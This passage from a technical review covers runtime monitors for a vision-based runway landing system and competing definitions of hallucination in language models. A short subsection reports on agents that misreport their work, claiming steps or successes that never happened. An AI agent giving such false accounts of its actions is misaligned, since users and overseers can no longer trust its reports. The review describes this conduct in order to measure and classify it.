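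Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, identify three monitoring targets in the 2024 guidance: the model's input, its output and its "situation representation", which they take to mean the features the model computes between input and output. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests questions for regulators to ask applicants, including where the boundaries of the operational domain lie, what the system should not be used for, and how the applicant will detect data drift, falling performance and unexpected behaviour after deployment. The questions leave the choice of detector and threshold to the applicant.

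### Why the rules are hard to write for images

A rule about altitude is easy to enforce because a program can compare an instrument's reading with a limit. But an image may consist of 150,000 numbers, and no limit on any of them corresponds to "clear daylight" or "the runway is fully visible". If developers could write a rule that recognised every fully visible runway, they would have little need for a neural network. Dario and colleagues point out that developers often turn to machine learning precisely because they cannot specify the task completely.

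Engineers can instead check the conditions with other sensors, such as a satellite positioning receiver. The receiver can check the aircraft's position, but it can't detect a dirty lens. Engineers can also set limits on measurable properties of the image, such as brightness, but a brightness limit only roughly matches a condition such as "no fog", since fog and low evening sun can affect brightness in similar ways.

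Showing that the training and test data cover the whole ODD, as EASA's guidance requires, is also hard, according to Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*. If an ODD has six variables and an engineer divides each into ten intervals, there are a million combinations, and the 6,410 training images in the runway study could fill at most 0.6% of them. Adding visibility as a seventh variable with ten levels would raise the number of combinations to ten million. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) says that EASA also gives developers only limited guidance on turning assumptions about the whole system into requirements for the model.

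Dario and colleagues wrote four rules for their runway detector:

- The runway has distinctive markings, such as a centreline.
- The aircraft is inside the landing cone of exactly one runway.
- The runway is fully visible in the image.
- It is clear daylight, with no fog, rain or other bad weather.

The landing cone is a set of six ranges. The aircraft must be 0.08 to 3 nautical miles away, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and no more than 4 degrees to either side, with its roll, pitch and yaw also within limits. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 images in the original training set met these limits, even though the dataset was made for runway detection. The researchers discarded the rest. Their ODD monitor checks only the cone, because the dataset doesn't record weather or lighting, so nothing directly enforces the ODD's other three rules.

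### Defining the category by the model's errors

Guérin and colleagues, who prefer to judge monitors by the errors they catch, define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs that it gets right:

scope of f = all inputs x for which f(x) = Ω(x)

Here f(x) is the model's answer and Ω(x) is the correct one. An input outside this set is out-of-model-scope (OMS), and a perfect monitor would reject all such inputs and no others. In the brightness test, the unaltered frog image was OMS because the classifier labeled it a ship, while the cat image at four times the normal brightness was in scope because the classifier labeled it correctly. A retrained network might get the frog right and the cat wrong, and its scope would then be different.

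The definition avoids the ambiguity of the OOD label, but it works only when there is a definite correct answer. It does not settle whether an overexposed picture of a dog should still count as a dog. For tasks such as locating a runway, it also needs an error tolerance, because no predicted position is exactly right.

Guérin and colleagues treat OOD and OMS as two ways of testing a monitor, so the same score can be evaluated either way. Dario and colleagues also use the terms to describe how a monitor works. They reserve "OOD monitor" for programs that examine only the input, possibly with other sensor data. They classify anything that uses the model's features or outputs as an OMS monitor, because an unusual feature may come from a strange input or from the model processing an ordinary one incorrectly. By this definition, confidence, energy and the Mahalanobis distance are all OMS scores,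 although researchers usually present them as OOD detectors.

### A perfect OOD detector still misses errors

Guérin and colleagues tested how many errors a perfect OOD detector would catch. Their design resembles that of Dang and colleagues' threshold study. They paired each of three familiar datasets with three sets of new classes, three changes in image quality and three adversarial attacks, which gave 27 datasets. They tested each one with two network architectures, DenseNet and ResNet, for a total of 54 trials.

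The researchers knew which images were OOD, so they could simulate a detector that rejected all of them and accepted every familiar image. They then measured its recall and precision, counting the network's errors as positives. Even for new classes, the median recall over 18 trials was below 0.93, so in at least half the trials the detector accepted more than 7% of the errors. Recall was lower still for altered images and attacks. Precision was perfect for new classes, since the network cannot be right about them, but substantially lower for the other two groups.

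The detector fails when it accepts familiar images that the network gets wrong, which is dangerous, and when it rejects unfamiliar images that the network gets right, which makes the system less available. The table shows what a perfect OOD detector would do with three mixtures of images, based on the accuracies from the brightness test (93.7% on ordinary images and 55.2% at a brightness factor of 3).

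| Mixture | Errors rejected | Errors accepted | Correct answers rejected | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary, 10,000 from new classes | 10,000 | 630 | 0 | 94% | 100% |
| 10,000 ordinary, 10,000 brightened | 4,480 | 630 | 5,520 | 88% | 45% |
| 9,900 ordinary, 100 from new classes | 100 | 624 | 0 | 14% | 100% |

The bottom row is closest to normal use, where unfamiliar inputs are rare. Most errors then occur on familiar inputs, which an OOD detector is supposed to accept.

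Rankings of real monitors also depend on the goal. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors in all 54 trials, and the order changed when they counted the network's errors instead of OOD images. A monitor called Outside-the-Box had the highest recall for errors but not for OOD images. This monitor records the smallest and largest value of each feature among the training examples of a class, and rejects an input if any feature falls outside its range.

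The same paper suggests improving such monitors by fitting them only to training examples that the network classifies correctly. Suppose a feature ranges from 2 to 5 for correctly classified cats, and one misclassified cat has a value of 9. Including that cat extends the accepted range to 9, so the monitor will accept other inputs that resemble the mistake. The ResNet in the study misclassified only 127 of 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Across the 54 trials, leaving out misclassified images raised the average recall of errors from 0.75 to 0.77, while average precision stayed at about 0.68.

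### Three monitors in series

Dario and colleagues combined all three kinds of monitor in their runway system. Each image passes through them in the order shown, and processing stops if any of them rejects it.

| Monitor | What it examines | What it compares this with | When it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | The aircraft's position and attitude | The six ranges of the landing cone | Before the runway detector |
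| OOD | Brightness, saturation, entropy and edges | The training images | Before the runway detector |
| OMS | The runway detector's internal values | Its values for correct detections in training | After the runway detector |

The OMS monitor works like Outside-the-Box, with ranges fitted only to correct detections. The researchers tested the system on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways. They counted an image as an error if the detector missed the runway or marked one in the wrong place. A predicted box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least 70% of the area the two boxes covered together. A box of the right size fails this test if it is shifted sideways by 18% of its width.

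Three measures describe the result, each as a share of all images:

- **Safety gain:** the detector is wrong and the monitor rejects the image.
- **Residual hazard:** the detector is wrong and the monitor accepts the image.
- **Availability cost:** the detector is right and the monitor rejects the image.

The last column of the next table is the selective risk, the error rate among accepted images. It follows from the other figures.

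| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD and OOD | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| ODD and OMS | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| OOD and OMS | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

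Together the monitors roughly halved the share of images that remained hazardous, from 20.2% to 10.5%. But they also rejected many images in which the detector had located the runway correctly, amounting to 31.1% of all images. The error rate among accepted images fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%, because the monitors rejected correct answers at almost as high a rate as errors.

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because the gain from combining monitors is close to the sum of their separate gains. This is weak evidence, since monitors that rejected images at random would produce a similar pattern. The ODD monitor rejected 20.5% of the images and caught errors on 4.6% of all images, while rejecting the same share at random would have caught errors on 4.1%. The OOD monitor caught errors on 4.1%, compared with 3.9% for random rejection. Only the OMS monitor did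 much better than chance, with 4.0% compared with 2.1%.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the ODD monitor, which is meant to enforce the design conditions rather than predict errors. If the aircraft is outside the landing cone, a regulator may want the system to reject the image even when the detector would have been right. The researchers judge that the monitors reject too many correct answers for use in safety-critical systems.

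### What happens when the images are corrupted

The OOD monitor has more to detect when the images have been altered. Dario and colleagues applied five kinds of corruption to the test images (extra brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and random noise), each at three levels of severity. The aircraft's recorded position stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not detect any of the corruptions. The table shows some of the results, as shares of all images with that corruption.

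| Corruption | Errors with no monitor | Residual hazard, OOD | Availability cost, OOD | Residual hazard, OMS | Availability cost, OMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 1.2% | 66.6% | 21.3% | 9.0% |
| Medium defocus blur | 42.1% | 0.0% | 57.9% | 32.7% | 11.6% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 32.7% | 13.4% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| Light noise | 31.9% | 0.0% | 67.9% | 28.0% | 11.4% |
| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 0.0% | 18.4% | 76.9% | 8.5% |

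The OOD monitor removed almost all the hazard from fog, defocus blur and noise by rejecting almost every image. It has no information about how well the runway detector performs, so under light noise it rejected the 68% of images that the detector got right along with the 32% that it got wrong. It accepted most images with medium frosted blur, presumably because this blur seldom makes any of the four image properties extreme.

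Dario and colleagues accept a large loss of availability on corrupted images because such images should be rare. If 1% of images had heavy fog, rejecting the correct ones among them would remove 0.7% of all images. The 15% that the OOD monitor wrongly rejects in the uncorrupted test is a much bigger obstacle because it applies to nearly every flight.

The OMS monitor did badly on the corrupted images. Under heavy noise, it caught only 4.7 of the 81.6 percentage points of error. The researchers explain that the monitor depends on the detector's internal values, which the corruption also disturbs. They therefore recommend filtering out clearly abnormal images first and leaving subtler cases to the monitor.

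### Weighing likely error against unfamiliarity

The runway system rejects an image only if at least one monitor raises an alarm, so two moderate warnings are not enough to reject it. A better rule adds the evidence together. Let r(x) be the chance that the model is wrong about input x if x is in-distribution. Let g(x) be the likelihood ratio, the density of x among OOD inputs divided by its density among in-distribution inputs.

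*Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) derives the best rule by comparing the expected costs of accepting and rejecting each input. Suppose an error on an in-distribution input costs 1 and rejecting such an input costs a. Accepting an OOD input costs c more than rejecting it, and a share π of all inputs are OOD. If p_in and p_out are the two densities, the costs to compare are:

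accept: (1 − π) × p_in(x) × r(x) + π × p_out(x) × c

reject: (1 − π) × p_in(x) × a

Dividing both by (1 − π) × p_in(x) gives the rule. The system should reject x when

r(x) + b × g(x) > a, where b = c × π/(1 − π)

With b = 0, this is Chow's rule. The next table uses b = 0.05 and a threshold of 0.3. These values fit a system where one input in 21 is OOD, accepting an OOD input is as bad as an error, and rejecting a familiar input is 30% as bad. The last two columns show what the system would do with the same threshold if it used only r or only g.

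| r | g | r + 0.05g | Combined rule | Error chance alone | Likelihood ratio alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 0.55 | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.405 | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| 0.20 | 3 | 0.35 | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| 0.20 | 1 | 0.25 | Accept | Accept | Accept |

The model classifies the input in the top row with 95% confidence, so a test of confidence alone would accept it, even though it is ten times as typical of OOD data as of familiar data. The input in the third row passes both separate tests, but its two moderate risks add up to more than the threshold.

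The decision also depends on how common OOD inputs are. If one input in 101 were OOD instead of one in 21, b would fall to 0.01 and the top row's total would fall to 0.15, so the system should accept that input.

Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derive the same form of rule from a different starting point. In their setup, the operator sets the share of inputs the system may reject and the relative importance of the two kinds of mistake, which determine the weight and the threshold. They also show that rejecting by confidence alone can be arbitrarily bad, because confidence contains no information about the OOD distribution.

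In *SCOD*, Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) describe the rule as a straight line, on a graph with axes r and g, that separates the inputs to accept from those to reject. An earlier method, SIRC, multiplies a confidence score by a function of an OOD score, which generally gives a curved boundary and therefore a worse rule. Franc et al. also prove that no method can reliably learn the best rule from in-distribution data alone without further assumptions, because such data do not determine g.

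One solution is to collect unlabelled inputs from a system already in use, which will include both familiar and OOD cases. Comparing this mixture with the familiar data gives an estimate of g. In the example with one OOD input in 21, an input with g = 10 has a density in the mixture of (20 × 1 + 1 × 10)/21 = 1.43 times its density in the familiar data. An engineer who can estimate that figure and knows the OOD share can calculate g. If no mixture is available, Narasimhan and colleagues substitute an existing OOD score for g. The rule then works well only if the score makes an accurate implicit assumption about what OOD inputs look like.

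A simpler system applies two thresholds in turn, first to an OOD score and then to confidence. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on a public benchmark. Adding an OOD score to confidence helped noticeably when the OOD images were very different from the training data, but only marginally when they were similar. Even the larger gains may be optimistic, because the thresholds were chosen to give the best result on the test labels, whereas an operator has to choose them in advance. With thresholds chosen this way, adding a second score can never make the result worse.

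Testing both tasks together can still change which model looks better. In one comparison by Li, Sha and colleagues, training a CIFAR-100 classifier on images with patches pasted in from other images made it better at rejecting handwritten digits, but made its confidence worse at separating correct answers from errors on familiar images. The classifier with standard training scored better on the joint measures.

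### One test for every kind of error

The distinction between familiar and OOD inputs disappears if the costs don't depend on it. Suppose any wrong answer costs 1, any rejection costs 0.3, and the model is always wrong on OOD inputs because they belong to new classes. The system should then reject an input when its total probability of a wrong answer exceeds 0.3. With one OOD input in 21, this probability is

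(r + 0.05g) / (1 + 0.05g)

The risk of error is 37% for the input in the top row of the table and 40% for the one below it, so the system rejects both, regardless of whether the risk comes from an unfamiliar class or an ambiguous picture.

Heng and Soh build on this idea in *Know When to Abstain*. Their ideal score is the likelihood ratio between cases the model gets right and cases it gets wrong. Among all rules that reject a given share of correct answers, a threshold on this ratio accepts the fewest wrong ones. The right and wrong cases can each include both familiar and shifted inputs, so the rule doesn't require deciding which inputs are OOD.

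Nobody knows this ratio exactly, so Heng and Soh approximate it with distances. One of their scores compares an input's distance to the nearest correctly classified training examples with its distance to the nearest misclassified ones. An input 2 units from the correctly classified examples and 1 unit from the misclassified ones gets a low score, even if an ordinary nearest-neighbour detector would accept it as close enough to the training data.

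They tested the scores with a version of CLIP on ImageNet and six variants, including sketches, artistic renderings and corrupted photographs. The table gives the average gap between each score's ranking and a perfect one, scaled so that a random ranking would get 1.

| Score | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Energy | 1.15 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.47 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.39 |
| Nearest neighbours, correct against misclassified | 0.23 |
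| Difference between the two largest logits | 0.20 |
| The last two combined | 0.16 |

Energy was worse than random at ranking CLIP's errors, although it had beaten confidence at detecting OOD images in earlier experiments. Separating the correct from the misclassified examples halved the gap for nearest neighbours. The difference between the two largest logits did slightly better and needs no stored examples. Gains were much smaller on product reviews with shifted data, where the best combination had a gap of 0.39, compared with 0.40 for confidence.

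The new distance scores need labelled examples of the model's successes and failures. On ImageNet, the combined score had a gap of 0.19 with all the labelled training images and 0.23 with 1% of them. With 0.1%, or about one image per class, the gap was 0.25, the same as for the logit difference alone.

### Why error monitors need labelled cases

A running system cannot check whether its answer is correct, so an OMS monitor can only estimate the chance of error. Engineers have to validate that estimate on labelled cases that resemble those the system will encounter. In the runway study, for example, the OMS monitor caught 20% of the detector's errors on the uncorrupted test images but only 6% under heavy noise, and labelled uncorrupted images alone would not have revealed this drop.

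The labelled cases should include some that the monitor rejects. Checking only the accepted ones would measure how many errors get through, but not how many correct answers the monitor rejects. Engineers also need to repeat the validation after retraining the model, because its scope will have changed.

Rule-based ODD monitors have the advantage that engineers can verify them without labelling any images, by checking that the program enforces the limits of the landing cone. This establishes only that the aircraft is inside the cone, where the detector may still be wrong.

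Valentin and colleagues instead propose checking the model's internal features. They define "out-of-model-scope" differently, as an input in which the model has not detected the features it needs for the task, such as runway edges and markings. They trained a network to locate the corners of a runway and broke its internal activity down into 512 recurring patterns. A simple classifier that checked for 34 of these patterns distinguished images containing the runway from images cropped to leave out all four corners, with an AUROC of 0.96. The test did not measure whether the monitor detects cases where the network recognizes the runway but misplaces its corners. Such an image would be out-of-model-scope under Guérin and colleagues' definition but could be in scope under Valentin and colleagues'.

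## What counts as a hallucination

A language model's claim can be judged against several standards, including a document in the prompt, the training data and the facts of the world. These can disagree, so two researchers may reach opposite verdicts on whether the same sentence is a hallucination. A runway detector avoids this problem because its output is judged only against the true position of the runway.

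### Source, world or training data

Research on summaries uses the source document as the standard. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) counts a summary as hallucinated if it contains anything the document does not support, even if it is true. Annotators checked one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles and found hallucinations in 73–79% of those from four programs and 77% of those by BBC journalists. The journalists had written their sentences as introductions to the articles, and often included true details that the articles did not repeat.

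*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) extends this standard to other kinds of generated text. It defines hallucination as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content" and distinguishes faithfulness, which is agreement with the source, from factuality, which is agreement with the world.

Many questions, such as when someone's birthday is, come without a source document. Kalai and colleagues define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood, so a wrong answer to such a question can count as one. Their definition excludes nonsense, which leading models rarely produce, and "I don't know", which isn't false.

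Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, object to using truth as the standard. They define hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the training data or the input, and treat factual accuracy as a separate problem. In one of their examples, a model whose training data end in September 2023 says that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. This was false by the end of 2024, because Paris had hosted the 2024 Games. It was not a hallucination, because it matched the training data. In another, a document places the 2024 Games on Mars, and a user asks where they took place according to the document. If the model answers "Paris", the answer is true but is a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

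This definition separates a model that invents things from one that is out of date. However, outsiders can rarely inspect the training data, so Bang and colleagues assume that it includes Wikipedia and base questions on that. They also ask about things that don't exist, which no training data should describe.

A theoretical framework that Kalai and Vempala published in 2024 defines hallucination without reference to truth. According to *Innovation* (2026), a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates in this framework if and only if it produces statements that are absent from Wikipedia, so even a correct new discovery would count. Ji and colleagues' definition, by contrast, can include text from the training data, for example when a model reveals a memorised phone number that is not in the source.

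### Confabulation

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) think it unhelpful to group together errors with different causes. They study confabulations, which they define as claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. An answer is arbitrary if it changes with irrelevant details, such as the random seed. For example, when asked which protein variant the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes correctly answered KRAS G12C and sometimes wrongly answered KRAS G12D.

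They exclude misconceptions that a model learned from its training data and repeats consistently, "lies" in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning.

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) use "confabulation" in almost the opposite sense. They count only confident errors as hallucinations, because readers know to check an answer that expresses doubt. To classify an error, they rephrase the question and vary the instructions and the settings for picking words. If any variant produces the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion, since the model evidently had access to the knowledge. If none does, and the model never expresses uncertainty, they call it a confabulation.

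| Answers to repeated questions | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sometimes G12D, sometimes the correct G12C | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| Always G12D, however the user phrases the question | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |
| A different wrong birthday each time, never the right one | Confabulation | Confabulation |

Kim and colleagues' label depends on how many paraphrases the tester tries. One more paraphrase can change the label from confabulation to semantic illusion, but never the reverse. In their tests, the labels stopped changing after about ten paraphrases.

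They also audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses "confabulation" more broadly than either group. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) applies the word to false content that a system presents confidently, output that departs from the prompt, and statements that contradict the system's earlier ones. Every wrong answer in the table would qualify if the model stated it confidently.

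Some of the disagreement is about the word "hallucination" itself. In psychiatry it means a perception without an external stimulus. Commenters told NIST that the term wrongly attributes human characteristics to machines. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a philosophical objection that language models are indifferent to truth rather than misperceiving anything.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

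Many papers divide hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic. In Ji and colleagues' survey, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one adds something that the source neither supports nor contradicts. For example, if a source says that the US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, a summary that gives the year as 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. If a source discusses COVID-19 vaccine trials without mentioning China, a summary saying that China has started trials contains an extrinsic hallucination, whether or not the claim is true.

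Later authors used the same words with different meanings. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) traces one such change to HalluLens. In *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Cossio (2025) combines two of the newer meanings of "extrinsic".

| Authors | Intrinsic | Extrinsic |
|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | Misrepresents information in the document | Adds information that is not in the document |
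| Ji and colleagues | Contradicts the source | The source can neither confirm nor refute it |
| Bang and colleagues | Inconsistent with the input | Inconsistent with the training data |
| Kalai and colleagues | Contradicts the prompt | Contradicts the training data or reality |
| Cossio | Contradicts the input | Inconsistent with the training data or reality |

These choices can change a measured hallucination rate severalfold. Maynez and colleagues tested several summarisers, including BERTS2S, which is built on Google's BERT language model. They found that 73% of its summaries contained something the source document didn't support. Excluding unsupported summaries that annotators found to be true lowers the figure to 65%, and counting only intrinsic hallucinations lowers it to 17%.

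### The reference-world definition

In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu and colleagues try to fit the existing definitions into one template. The template has four parts, which the model's evaluator must fill in.

The first is the reference world, which encodes what is true. Formally, it consists of possible states of the world, possible histories of the interaction, and rules for which combinations can occur. In practice it might be a document, a database, a game or a collection of facts about the real world.

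The second part, the view function, selects the part of that world relevant to the input. In the paper's examples, this is the part the model can access. A model answering from memory may have no access to the reference, but the reference still applies. If such a model outputs the claim that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, the claim is false because Jon Fosse won it.

The third part is a conflict policy, a rule for which source takes priority when sources disagree. For example, a retrieved document might override the model's memory.

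The last part is a truth function, which takes the input x and a single claim c from the output:

T(x, c) = true, false or unknown

An output contains a hallucination if T returns "false" for at least one of its claims. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Freedonia, and the system retrieves a page that describes Freedonia as a fictional country from a 1933 film with no real capital. The model answers that the capital is Freedstadt and the population is two million. If the retrieved page takes priority, the claim about the capital is false. The claim about the population is unknown because the page has no population figure.

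### Does Sherlock Holmes have an address?

Liu and colleagues introduce their definition with an example. A model receives the passage "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and the question "Where does Sherlock Holmes live?" It replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. They suggest that a researcher working on summaries might call this reply a hallucination, while one working on general questions might not.

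The table shows the truth function applied to the claim "Sherlock Holmes has no real address". The last row uses a different passage, one that doesn't mention where Holmes lives.

| Reference | Conflict policy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The passage alone | None needed | False |
| The passage and real-world facts | The passage takes priority | False |
| The passage and real-world facts | Real-world facts take priority | True |
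| A passage that says only that Holmes plays the violin | None needed | Unknown |

The second and third rows have the same reference, so their verdicts differ only because of the policy. Both "false" verdicts depend on reading the passage as a description of the real world. If the evaluator reads it as a description of the stories, there is no conflict, since Holmes can live in Baker Street in fiction and have no address in reality. Shortening the claim in the model's reply to "Holmes has no address" would remove the word "real" and lose this distinction.

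Even if the reply is judged true, the model may have failed to follow the request, because the user probably wanted the address in the passage.

### Agents that misreport their work

An agent is a language model that takes actions, such as searching a mailbox or editing files. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) defines an agent's hallucination as an action that is unfaithful to the agent's instructions, the task history or what the agent currently observes. By this definition, not every wrong action is a hallucination, because an agent can also plan badly with accurate information.

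Liu and colleagues illustrate the boundary with a payment page. The user tells an agent to click "Submit", but the page has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel" buttons. The agent says it will click the Submit button, then tries to click it even though it doesn't exist. This is a hallucination because the action implies a false claim about the page. Choosing "Cancel" while describing the page correctly would be a planning error or a failure to follow instructions.

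An agent can also misreport what it has done. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) uses the term "execution hallucination" for claims to have completed steps that never took place. *Agent-Diff* (2026) labels false reports by type. Claiming an action missing from the record is an "action hallucination", claiming success despite evidence of failure is an "outcome hallucination", and describing a file that the agent never created is a "state hallucination".

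One sentence may need several checks. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) gives the example "you have 3 emails from Alice about the deadline". This implies that the agent searched the mailbox, that the search returned three emails from Alice, and that all three concern the deadline. Suppose the log shows that a search returned three emails from Alice, and it lists their subjects, "Deadline moved", "New deadline" and "Friday", but not their text. The first two claims are true according to the log, but the third is unknown because the email with the subject "Friday" may not be about the deadline.

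Whether "3 emails" counts as a hallucination also depends on what we check it against. If the search tool missed a fourth email, the number agrees with the log but not with the mailbox. The log is enough to check whether the agent reported the search result honestly, but we need to check the mailbox to know whether the user can rely on the number.

### Descriptions of images

According to Ji and colleagues, "hallucination" in computer vision first meant the desirable technique of filling in plausible detail, for instance to sharpen a low-resolution picture. Researchers later applied the word to captions that mention objects missing from the image.

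For a caption, the reference is usually the image. Suppose a black-and-white photograph shows a car outside a house, and a model describes "a red car and a bicycle outside a house". The mention of a bicycle is false if the whole area is visible and contains none, but the photograph doesn't show whether the car is red. If the user adds a note that the car is blue, the evaluator needs a policy on whether to trust it.

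A false description can have more than one cause. Liu and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark, HallusionBench, that separates "language hallucination", where the model's expectations override what the image shows, from "visual illusion", where the model misinterprets the image. The truth function returns "false" in both cases, so it can't distinguish the two causes.

### What the unified definition gains and loses

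The template is useful mainly because it turns some arguments about definitions into choices that an evaluator can state. The answer "Tokyo" is false against a list of Olympic host cities from December 2024 but true against one from September 2023. An evaluator can therefore reproduce Bang and colleagues' verdict by choosing the older list, without a separate concept of hallucination.

The template fits some earlier definitions less well. Ji and colleagues call a claim an extrinsic hallucination if the source neither supports nor contradicts it, but Liu and colleagues' truth function would return "unknown" for that claim, which does not count as a hallucination. An evaluator could add a rule that everything missing from the source is false. Such claims would then count as hallucinations, but the rule would also label many true statements false, including details in the BBC journalists' summaries.

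Liu and colleagues are also unclear about whether every false claim counts. Under their formal definition, one false claim is enough, whatever caused it. Later in the paper, they reserve the word for mistaken beliefs about the world and exclude errors of incentive, where a model may detect its own uncertainty but has learned to sound confident. The wrong birthdays from DeepSeek-V3 satisfy the formal definition, but the later passage would exclude them if they were errors of incentive. An evaluator who sees only the output can't tell a mistaken belief from an error of incentive, and so can apply only the formal definition.

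*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark by several of the same researchers, shows how broad the formal definition is. It tests models on simple grid-based games, chess positions and records of software tasks, where a program can work out the correct answers. When predicting the result of a hypothetical chess move, GPT-5.5 had a "hallucination rate" of 48.3% without extended reasoning and 0.3% with it. The formal definition counts every wrong answer about the board as a hallucination, though most people would probably describe the gap as a difference in how well the model calculates.

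*HalluWorld* also includes questions that the model cannot answer from what it has seen, where the correct response is to say so. GPT-5.5 with reasoning got 0.1% of these wrong in the grid games but 23.1% in the software records. The benchmark counts any definite answer to such a question as a hallucination, even a guess that matches the hidden facts. This is stricter than the formal definition, which requires a false claim.

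The rival definitions distinguish between causes of error, which a verdict of "false" does not. A model may give the wrong protein for a drug because it never learned the right one, because it learned a false one from an unreliable website, or because the wording of the question misled it. Farquhar and colleagues separate the second case from arbitrary guesses, and Kim and colleagues separate the third from the other two. The cause affects how well a remedy works. When Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations, the methods for reducing them worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations. An evaluator can use the reference-world definition to decide whether a claim is false, but needs further tests to find out why the model made it.

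Whether hallucination is avoidable depends partly on the definition. Cossio restates a theorem from *Hallucination is Inevitable*, in which each input has exactly one correct output and any other output is a hallucination. Under this definition, for any computable language model there is a set of correct answers that the model will fail to match on some input, however long it trains. But "I don't know" is then also a hallucination whenever the correct output is something else. A model that always says "I don't know" would be useless, but Kalai and colleagues point out that it makes no errors if abstaining doesn't count as one, so it never hallucinates in their sense.

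### Conditions for a definite label

An evaluator has to name the reference used to label a claim, such as Wikipedia, and give its date or version so that others can check the label. If the reference combines several sources, the evaluator also needs a rule for resolving disagreements between them. The label "hallucination" then means only that the claim disagrees with this reference. If that version of Wikipedia contains a mistake, a true claim that contradicts it will be labeled a hallucination.

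The output must also contain claims that can be checked against the reference, such as "Revenue was $2.1 billion" rather than "the company had an inspiring year". Even a specific answer is hard to check when the question is ambiguous. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a user asks about phones and means landlines, but the model answers about mobile phones. The exchange doesn't show which kind the user meant.

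An evaluator should label individual claims as well as whole answers. If each claim has a 1% chance of being false, independently of the others, an answer with five claims has a 5% chance of containing at least one falsehood, and an answer with 50 claims has a 39% chance. If only whole answers were labeled, a model that writes longer answers would appear to hallucinate more, even though each of its claims is just as reliable.

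An evaluator who divides an answer into claims must keep the hedges. "Kalai was born on 3 July" is false, but "Kalai may have been born on 3 July" expresses uncertainty. Liu and colleagues leave statements such as "X is likely true" outside their framework unless the model gives a number, as in "70% likely". Even then, one wrong answer doesn't refute the stated probability, so the evaluator would have to check the model's calibration over many statements. Kim and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting expressed uncertainty separately.

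The evaluator also needs an "unknown" verdict for claims that the reference neither confirms nor contradicts. Reporting these claims separately lets readers decide whether they matter for their purpose. A hospital might reject a summary that adds an unverified allergy to a patient's record, while someone chatting about tennis may not mind an unsupported remark about a player.

Finally, as Kalai and colleagues note, fiction that the user requested needs an exemption. A story about a detective in Baker Street isn't a claim that the detective exists. The exemption applies only to checks against the real world, so an evaluator can still check the story against the user's outline. If the outline says that the detective has a sister and the story makes her an only child, the story contradicts its source.

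## Checking claims against evidence

After choosing a reference, an evaluator must compare the model's output with it. For a long answer, this usually takes six steps: splitting the text into atomic claims, restoring missing context, choosing which claims to check, retrieving evidence, judging whether the evidence supports each claim, and combining the verdicts. A program can do all six steps, but errors can occur at each one.

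### Five claims about Marie Curie

Suppose a language model writes this short biography, and the reference is an encyclopedia article about Curie:

> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics and won another, in chemistry, eight years later. She died in 1944. As a student she kept a canary.

An atomic claim is small enough to be true, false or unknown by itself. The second sentence contains two atomic claims, so the biography has five. If a program doesn't separate them, it has to give one verdict for both prizes, even if only one is right. Splitting can also go too far and remove a condition. For example, it could turn "The drug is safe for adults with healthy kidneys" into "The drug is safe for adults", which is a different claim.

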